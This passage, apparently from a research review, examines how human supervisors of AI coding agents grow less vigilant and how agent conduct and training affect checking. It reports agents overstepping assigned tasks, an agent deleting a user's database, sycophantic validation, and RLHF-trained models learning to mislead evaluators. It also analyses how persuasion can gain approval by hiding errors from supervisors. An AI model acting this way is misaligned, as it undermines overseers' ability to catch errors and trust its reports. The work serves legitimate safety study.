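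Mackworth's work had already suggested that people cannot monitor well for much more than half an hour when little happens. Taking over is also difficult because operators who no longer run a plant by hand lose the skill and find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. They need time to work out what state the plant is in, and they have to act when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge pointed out that the operators of the time had learned by running plants manually, but later generations would not. The most successful automation might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because operators intervene least often.

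Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents and add that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the basic skills. In signal detection terms, a supervisor who loses skill loses sensitivity, and knowing the agent's error rate would not restore it.

Bainbridge made an argument and did not report an experiment. The most prominent recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. In the later period, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used the AI.

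Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI during the same months, so other changes that winter could have contributed. Workload is an obvious candidate, because the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture, such as the reason for their examination.

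Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time for so much experience to fade. They may have become used to seeing a box around each polyp and searched less actively when there was no box. That change in attention might reverse quickly. To distinguish lost skill from reduced attention, researchers could give AI to a randomly chosen group of doctors, test everyone without it at intervals, and measure how fast any loss disappeared after the AI was removed. Until then, the study is a good reason to look for skill loss but only weak evidence of its size.

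### What carries over to AI agents

Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency only when people had other tasks to do. The same probably applies to people supervising AI agents, since they often delegate a task so that they can do something else. A supervisor who only watches one agent might stay more alert, but would lose much of the time that using the agent saves.

It is less clear how far the results apply to open-ended output. Participants in these experiments knew to look for a double jump, a hammer or a gauge in the red zone. Mitchell and colleagues note that long texts and code often have no single correct answer to check against, and that an agent produces intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Skitka's students failed to make checks that took only a glance at an infallible gauge, and a supervisor who has to read code for twenty minutes has a stronger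 reason to skip the check. But reading code is much less monotonous than watching a pointer, so the decline Mackworth found within half an hour may be smaller or slower. The percentages from these experiments are not estimates of how many errors an agent's supervisor would miss.

An agent's errors are also more varied than the faults in a laboratory task, and this variety can make an unusual error very hard to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

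Varied performance might also help. An agent that is excellent at one task and poor at the next resembles the changing system that kept Parasuraman's participants alert. But this works only if the supervisor notices the poor performance, because an agent whose bugs go undiscovered will seem constantly reliable.

The supervisor of an AI agent is often also its user. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this person is pursuing a goal of their own while approving actions, judging their safety and foreseeing their consequences. Stopping the agent delays work the user wants finished, whereas a radar operator who reported a suspicious blip was doing the job. Unlike radar operators, users know what the work is for and often suffer directly if it goes wrong, which should make them more careful. But they may also lose the practice that would keep them able to judge the work. Someone who hands most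 of their programming to an agent, for example, gets less practice at a skill they need to review its code.

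## What happens to people who supervise software agents

Direct evidence about people supervising AI agents is recent, and nearly all of it comes from programming. The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement from August.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers refused in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated check that Anthropic built to review an agent's actions in the user's place blocked 937 of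 the same commands (89%).

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers blocked. Subtraction gives the other two figures in this table.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers did worse on the commands that the automated check missed. They refused 5.2% of the commands it allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their misses had been independent of the check's, as in Radpour's calculation for a researcher and an AI assistant, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught six, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

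13.6% is a poor estimate of how often engineers would stop such a command at work. The testers had no database to lose, and approving a risky command in a test environment can be reasonable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about approval prompts, and 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made them more careful than usual. The command that deleted Alexey Grigorev's database came with a sensible-sounding reason. Having nothing to lose probably matters more, so people guarding a live system would probably stop such a command more than 13.6% of the time, but the experiment can't show how much more.

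Anthropic does not report how often the testers wrongly refused ordinary commands, so their sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) are unknown. Claude Code users overall reject about 3% of approval prompts. If the testers wrongly refused ordinary commands at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. That d′ is very low for telling a clearly dangerous command from a routine one, which suggests that many testers never read the prompt.

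Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers, and its *Running auto mode in production* promotes the check by saying that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. The developer Simon Willison recalls that Cat Wu of Anthropic told a conference audience, some weeks before the results came out, that the main risks were far lower with the check than with an average human reviewer. This interest doesn't cast doubt on the count of 143, since an outside vendor recorded the decisions. But Anthropic chose to compare its product with hired testers who had little at stake, which probably makes the product look better.

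### Does repetition cause the decline?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. This may well be habituation, in which people respond less to a request because it has been repeated.

Anthropic's results could also arise without any tester becoming less careful. Suppose that 17% of testers read every prompt and always refuse the dangerous one, while the rest never read any. Reading takes time, so the readers get through fewer prompts, and perhaps only 5% of the testers who reach a 51st prompt are readers. This would produce exactly the results that Anthropic reports. Tiredness is another possible explanation, since testers who have answered 50 prompts have usually been working for longer.

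Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, or how many testers were in the early and late groups. Random timing would help, but it would not be enough if some testers finished their sessions before reaching 50 prompts. To isolate the effect of repetition, an experimenter would have to assign each tester's swap in advance, make sure everyone reached it, and vary the number of prompts separately from the time worked. The figures are therefore good evidence that people catch less late in long sessions, but weaker evidence that the earlier prompts cause this.

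Anthropic's usage records raise a similar problem. Users accept 97% of approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The 97% alone is weak evidence about vigilance, because most prompts concern safe commands and a perfectly vigilant supervisor would approve nearly all of them. The higher rejection rate for plans is more informative, since it shows that users readily object when the agent gives them something they want to judge. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors either.

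Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

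People can approve things they shouldn't even in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a simulated day of only 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading someone's bank activity to help budget for a trip. Salerno and colleagues report that people explicitly approved most of the overreach. These actions looked helpful, so someone could approve them even after reading the prompt carefully.

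Approval prompts can also give supervisors too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but does not show what the script contains. More vigilance would not help much with such a prompt unless the supervisor opened the script. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often approval fails.

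### Four hundred code reviewers

Code review gives the supervisor more to examine than a one-line command does. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from AI agents. The 11,429 reviews came from public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. Reviewers approved 30.1% of pull requests in the first half of their records and 36.8% in the second half.

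The same trend looks larger when each reviewer's reviews are split into ten groups, from earliest to latest. A reviewer could approve a pull request, request changes or only comment.

| Step of experience | Approved | Requested changes | Only commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27.9% | 11.2% | 60.9% |
| Fourth | 28.1% | 7.9% | 64.0% |
| Seventh | 32.6% | 7.3% | 60.1% |
| Tenth | 42.4% | 5.6% | 52.0% |

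Requests for changes fell mostly in the first few steps, while approvals rose mostly in later ones, although the figures are noisy. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% did not change.

Over the same ten steps, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of habituation, because they think reviewers who had merely learned that the agents were reliable would have approved more while inspecting the code just as closely.

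That argument is weak because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. They acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if the agents had improved. They also found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers usually have fewer complaints about the pull requests they approve, so this would happen whether or not anyone had stopped reading.

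Yu and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Pull requests did not get smaller, so later approvals were not just approvals of shorter changes. Reviewers also did not become more lenient about everything. In January, they approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's in the same projects. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. This comparison covers all reviews in each month and does not follow individual reviewers, and the July figure for people is based on only 207 reviews. The comparison makes general leniency unlikely, but we would expect the same result if agents' code had improved.

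They also argue that the change comes from reviewers' experience rather than the passage of time. For each reviewer, they fitted a model predicting approval from both the date and the number of reviews already done, and found that experience had the clearer effect. This is hard to establish because a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and half of the reviewers had no more than 17 reviews. If the agent had improved over the same months, the data would look much the same as if reviewers had relaxed with experience.

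The median time between someone opening a pull request and a reviewer responding rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. Reviewers may have had a growing backlog or left agents' pull requests until last, so an evaluator could be badly wrong to treat a long delay as a sign of careful review.

### Did the agents differ?

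Evaluators who want to score agents need to know whether one agent changes its reviewers more than another. Yu and colleagues calculated the change in approval rate for each of four agents. They also looked separately at people who had reviewed the work of at least two agents.

| Agent | Repeat reviewers | Change in approval rate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Change among people who reviewed several agents |
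|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 | +9.8 |
| Devin | 95 | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 | +8.7 |
| Codex | 51 | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 | +9.4 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 | −10.3 |

Copilot's reviewers changed most, but the intervals are too wide to show that the agents differ. Among people who had reviewed several agents, the changes for Copilot, Devin and Codex were almost the same (the figure for Cursor comes from only ten reviewers). This suggests that people may develop one general attitude to agents' code and apply it to each agent they review. If so, carry-over between agents would also distort a ranking based on changes in approval rates. However, the sample has only 75 combinations of reviewer and agent, and hardly anyone had enough reviews of two agents for a direct comparison.

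Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, later reanalyzed the same 11,429 reviews by 400 reviewers, so their work is not a second confirmation. They expected the wording of comments to deteriorate as reviewers grew used to agents. They measured the variety of words, the predictability of words, how often comments referred to specific code, and how often comments asked a question or suggested an action. None of the four measures declined significantly. The average comment had 17.6 words at the first step of experience and 17.5 at the last.

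Reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments, but those comments were as long and specific as before. This would happen if they examined some pull requests as carefully as ever and approved others without reading them, as the supervisor in the earlier example did with three in eight actions. It would also happen if more pull requests had nothing wrong with them.

The reanalysis did find, using a language model that compares the meanings of sentences, that the content of each reviewer's comments changed over time. But reviewers changed in different ways, and someone who moves to a new part of a project will naturally write about different things. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how specific the comments were. The wording of comments therefore gives evaluators a poor early warning of falling vigilance.

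### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

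Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, an evaluator who counted only answers to approval prompts would mistake a change of method for a loss of vigilance.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Users who have switched on automatic approval can no longer refuse an action at a prompt, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. Comparing all the ways users stop the agent would be more useful, but Anthropic does not do this. Users also interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already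 had enough help.

Anthropic notes that experienced users may also have harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's default at the time was to ask for approval of every action, so some users who turned this off were changing a setting they had never wanted. The data on experience cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the report came out in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before they reached that many sessions.

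In records from Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been justified in checking less because Claude was doing better. But Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so any failures that both it and the staff overlooked would count as successes.

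### What developers say they do

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about approval prompts over time, 31.8% said they watched the agent less closely after it had performed reliably, and 20.6% said they approved prompts by default. One developer had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all much alike.

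Besides habituation, the developers described the effects of time pressure. One with three hours to deliver some work said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another said he often approved requests without much thought because he was in a rush. Vigilance could also rise again, as when one developer became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

Self-reports depend heavily on the question. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions and 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined, but when asked how they handled prompts, only 47.7% said they read them carefully. Most (76.6%) said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Such requests can do the most damage, yet in Anthropic's experiment 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The two groups were different and the testers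 had less to lose, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people overrate their own care. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were similarly confident while missing planted faults.

A person can also be careful about one part of an agent's work and careless about another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A reviewer reads code after the agent has written it, but an action may delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. An agent's effect on code review therefore cannot be used as a measure of its effect on action approval.

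Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so they did not seem to compensate for the added freedom by checking more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after accounting for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other developers did.

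The survey took place at one time, so it cannot show whether careless approval or knowing about a security problem came first. Someone who approves actions carelessly may be more likely to run into a security problem and so know about one. Some approvals that look careless may also be sensible, since a familiar, low-risk action needs little review. Wu and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that people review prompts less closely as a session goes on.

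Half of the developers in the survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to agree, which fits Parasuraman and colleagues' finding about competing tasks.

Supervising an agent is harder when the work is unfamiliar. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One had used an agent to ship a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit" to him, but he had little ability to recognize a mistake.

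The studies disagree about how often people watch agents work. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did, but 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watched the output and intervened when necessary, and 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. The interviews took place a year earlier, with developers who mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Longer tasks may have given the later respondents more reason to watch. It is also easier to tick a box saying that one monitors an agent than to describe doing it to an interviewer.

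### A right answer from the wrong method

Scientists also face the problem that an agent can reach the right answer in an unacceptable way. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly, then averaged those. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed the check. The researchers discovered the problem only when they looked at how the agent had calculated the result.

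This result was correct, but the same method would probably give a wrong answer with a less typical fly. A supervisor who accepted the result therefore missed an error only if a flawed method counts as one. An evaluation that plants errors only in final results would not measure whether supervisors notice flaws in the method.

The lead researcher also showed how a supervisor can check a long analysis without reading all of it. For a task about walking, he plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. They should move in opposite directions, so if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A well-chosen plot like this may reveal more than the agent's log, even if the supervisor spends much less time on it. But it can miss some errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and if the agent overlooks this, every label shifts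 by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

Passi and Singh also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. Their fieldwork did not test this, since it did not compare supervisors of more and less reliable agents. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues and the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, so these works agree partly because they share an author.

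### How vigilance changes over time

Anthropic's experiment and the code-review data have different weaknesses, which makes them more convincing together. In the experiment, the dangerous command did not become safer late in the session, so an improving agent cannot explain why fewer people refused it, although different people saw it early and late. Yu and colleagues followed the same reviewers over time, so a change in who was reviewing cannot explain most of the rise in approvals, but improving code might. These findings, along with developers' reports that they have become less careful, make it likely that many people check individual actions and pull requests less as they get used to an agent. How much less is uncertain, because no one has followed the same supervisors for months while knowing which of the agent's actions were wrong.

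It is also unclear how long the change lasts. Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session, whereas the reviewers changed over months. If supervisors recover overnight, a break would solve much of the problem. If they start each session a little less alert than the last, a one-day evaluation would miss most of the agent's effect.

None of these studies fully measured a vigilance effect, because none randomly assigned people to different agents and compared how many errors they caught. The comparison of Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor came closest, but it relied on whichever agents people happened to review, and it found no clear difference.

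If Anthropic's early and late figures are roughly right, the effect on action approval may also matter less than the fall in the catch rate suggests. When the catch rate drops from 17% to 5%, the number of dangerous commands that get through rises from 83 to 95 in every 100, an increase of about 14%. An agent could offset this by attempting about 13% fewer dangerous commands. Supervisors catch so few of these commands even at first that their vigilance has little room to fall, so a vigilance score would probably be more useful for evaluating agents on plans and code review, where people still object.

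## How an agent's conduct and training change checking

To find how much of a change in checking is due to the agent, an experimenter has to vary one feature of the agent's behavior and keep everything else the same. Researchers have done this for explanations, warmth and agreement, though mostly with chatbots. There is less evidence on the effects of how often an agent asks for approval and how confident it sounds.

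### How often the agent asks

An agent that constantly asks for approval can use up its supervisor's attention, as in Turan's model, and it also makes dangerous requests a smaller share of all requests. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and asks about every one, the supervisor should refuse one request in 100. If it recognizes 900 actions as harmless and asks only about the other 100, the supervisor should refuse one in ten. Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 30% of targets that appeared one time in 100 and 16% of targets that appeared one time in ten. If supervisors missed dangerous requests at the same rates, asking less would cut the number of dangerous actions the supervisor misses from 3 to 1.6.

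This works only if the agent knows which actions are dangerous. If it wrongly treated two of the ten as harmless, about 3.3 would get through, slightly more than if it had asked about everything.

An agent can also group its requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting it finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, so the supervisor can judge related actions side by side. This would not help with irreversible actions, since the agent would already have taken them. Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single actions, perhaps partly because people think harder about a larger request.

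### Confident and fluent reports

Reading an agent's report is quicker than checking its work, so a supervisor is tempted to judge the work by the report. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people thought a chatbot's answers were accurate because they were fluent or merely because they included citations. Fluency is a poor sign of accuracy because language models write fluently whether or not they are right. An agent's confidence can be more informative, but it can also lead people to put less effort into checking, as in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

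People can also doubt an AI's answer and then let the AI reassure them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people solve quizzes, summarize an article and plan a trip using a chatbot whose answers contained planted falsehoods. Some people who relied heavily on the false answers hesitated, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accepted what it had said. A log would record the question as checking, but these people had only consulted the same source again. Everyone used the same chatbot, so the study can't show whether they would have kept their doubts if the chatbot had sounded less sure.

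### Explanations

An explanation gives the supervisor a specific claim to compare with other evidence. It can also make a wrong recommendation so convincing that the supervisor doesn't look for other evidence.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues report two US Army experiments on this. In a simulation, each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. A software agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Messages from a commander contained the information needed to spot the wrong ones. One group saw only the agent's suggestions, another also saw its reasons, and a third saw its reasons and the age of the underlying information. Each experiment had 60 participants. In one, they had information about the current route only, and in the other they also had information about the suggested alternative.

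| What the agent provided | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6), current route only | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6), both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 1.50 |

When people knew only about the current route, seeing the agent's reasons cut wrong acceptances by almost two-thirds, and they did not take significantly longer to decide. The reasons probably helped them see what to compare with the commander's messages.

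When people knew about both routes, the differences were not statistically significant. They accepted only one wrong suggestion in six even when the agent gave no reasons, which left little room for improvement. Knowing about the alternative route seems to have helped at least as much as the agent's reasons did, although this comparison is between two separate experiments.

The experiment with both routes also shows why false alarms matter. On average, the three groups rejected 3.75, 3.80 and 3.10 of the 12 correct suggestions, in the order of the table, and all got about 13 of the 18 decisions right. The group that saw the information's age accepted more suggestions, both correct and incorrect. A higher threshold for objecting would produce this pattern, though it may be due to chance.

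These participants were supervising an agent, which makes the results more relevant than those of most chatbot studies. But the agent followed a script, and the reasons it gave described the information behind its suggestions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a language model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its action. A wrong explanation can also do harm. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong.

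An honest explanation can still be useless if it leaves out the fact that matters. Claude Code's explanation for running the "destroy" command included nothing that Alexey Grigorev could compare with the state file, where the mistake was.

### Flagged doubts

In the experiment with one route, people who saw how old the information was as well as the reason accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw only the reason, even though the age was a mild warning. Wright and colleagues think the age made the situation ambiguous and so encouraged complacency. People may not have known what to do about a four-hour-old report. Grigorev, by contrast, could have acted on a warning that the agent had replaced his state file with an older one. Warning people about a specific problem may be more effective than only suggesting caution.

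Warnings also draw attention away from everything else. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 actions, and its supervisor catches 25 of them without any warnings. The agent then starts flagging the 100 actions it is least sure about, and the supervisor catches 90% of the errors among flagged actions but only 20% of the others. On average, the supervisor now catches 34.5 errors if the flags cover 35 of the 50, but only 20.5 if they cover 15. The flags have to cover at least 22 errors for the supervisor to catch more than before.

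In both cases the supervisor has become less vigilant about unflagged work. An evaluator who planted errors only in that work would conclude that the agent's warnings were harmful, even when they helped overall.

READY's clinical audits showed that agents differ in how well they can tell when they are wrong. Liu and colleagues note that an agent's expressed uncertainty is less useful when the agent is poorly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. A supervisor may be worse off with a poorly calibrated agent that flags its doubts than with one that flags nothing.

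### Warmth

A friendly tone might make people less wary of an AI system. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 199 people who answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong about half the questions. Some people used a neutral chatbot, while others used a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" Everyone could consult other sources, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

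Warmth did not significantly affect whether people consulted other sources or how accurate they were. But the odds that someone agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = .030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance without people noticing.

That conclusion is too specific. When the chatbot was right, warmth raised the odds of agreement by almost as much, though this narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Across all answers, the effect was not significant either (p = .077). If warmth does anything, it probably makes people more willing to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong, which in signal detection terms means a higher threshold for objecting. The test may also have understated the effect, because people already found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.78 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.66 for the warm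 one.

Individual habits mattered much more than the chatbot's tone. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to open them when the chatbot was wrong. Those with more trust in chatbots consulted outside sources much less, but the researchers measured trust after the task, which may have affected it. In a small comparison of two agents, a few habitual checkers in one group could easily hide a real difference between the agents or create a false one.

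### Agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when doing so is inaccurate, could affect supervision because some errors start with the supervisor. An agent that praises a supervisor's bad plan removes a chance to catch the error.

The best evidence on sycophancy comes from personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper also reports three experiments on conflicts between people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table compares participants who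 received approval with those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

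In the first and last of these experiments, people who received approval also rated their trust in the AI's ability 6 to 8% higher and their inclination to use it again for similar questions 13% higher. Approval also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those who received approval, 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received disapproval.

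A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to repair the relationship. Together with the weak results for warmth in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that what an AI endorses matters more than how friendly it sounds. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. A questionnaire about trust could therefore miss some of an agent's influence.

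The experiments had no neutral condition, so they do not show how a sycophantic chatbot compares with one that weighs both sides. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that condemned them.

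These experiments were about advice, and nobody in them checked an agent's work. To apply them to supervision, we have to assume that approval of a plan affects people much as approval of their behavior in a quarrel does, and that the added trust leads them to check less. We also have to assume that the effect lasts after people see evidence against the agent. That is doubtful for much of programming, where a failed test can quickly show that the agent was wrong. It is more plausible for questions that tests don't settle, such as whether an agent needs access to a live database.

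Data on real conversations have a similar limit. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from a week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. The risk of false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), most often because of sycophantic validation. Moderate or severe risk of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

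The low figure for software doesn't show that developers check Claude's work, because an initial screening removed purely technical uses and the classification treated help with technical tasks as harmless to the user's control over their actions. The study would probably not have counted someone who approved a hundred commands without reading them. It is more relevant to model training, because users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than average.

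### Training on approval

Ratings like these can shape a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted scores. This rewards approval, which differs from correctness whenever people cannot tell good work from bad.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with question answering and programming. Models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the output was wrong. Training on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test, improved correctness, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this training did not improve the models' explanations. Evaluators generally found them unconvincing and often answered "unsure".

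A more accurate model can therefore leave people more doubtful. This complicates scoring agents on vigilance, since people might check such a model more than necessary and a more persuasive one too little.

The experiment is now two years old, and its evaluators judged answers and programs rather than supervising an agent. Sharma and colleagues say that developers now often also train on synthetic data based on written principles, but that human feedback remains central. Programming agents can also learn from automatic tests, which resemble the perfect reward when they cover everything that matters. But tests of the code would not reward an agent for describing its work honestly.

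More recent studies support part of the argument. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. Sharma and colleagues found that a model that predicts human preferences sometimes rated the reply with more disempowerment potential higher, even though its training had explicitly favored helpful, honest and harmless replies. Both results show that approval can reward the wrong behavior, but neither study trained a model on that approval to see what it would learn.

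### When tired approval counts as success

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervision and training could form a feedback loop. A tired supervisor approves quickly, perhaps because the agent's rationale reads well. If developers count that approval as success, later training favors confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next supervisor then finds it easier to approve without looking, even if no developer intended that.

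Signal detection theory makes the argument more precise. Let p be the share of the agent's actions that are correct, with H and F the catch and false-alarm rates as before. The share of actions that the supervisor approves is

A = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)(1 − H)

If p rises by one percentage point, approval rises by H − F points. For a supervisor with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the increase is 0.70 points. If these rates fall to 50% and 2%, as in the earlier example, the increase is 0.48 points. A less vigilant supervisor therefore rewards the agent less for getting things right.

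Training can also raise approval by making errors harder to notice. If 95% of actions are correct, a ten-point fall in the catch rate raises approval by half a point. To gain as much by doing better work, the agent would have to get about another 0.7% of its actions right with the careful supervisor, and just over another 1% with the less vigilant one. Persuasion therefore becomes more rewarding relative to better work as vigilance falls. But once a supervisor catches almost nothing, the agent has little left to gain from persuasion, so the loop should eventually weaken.

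Researchers have observed some steps of the loop but not the whole.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
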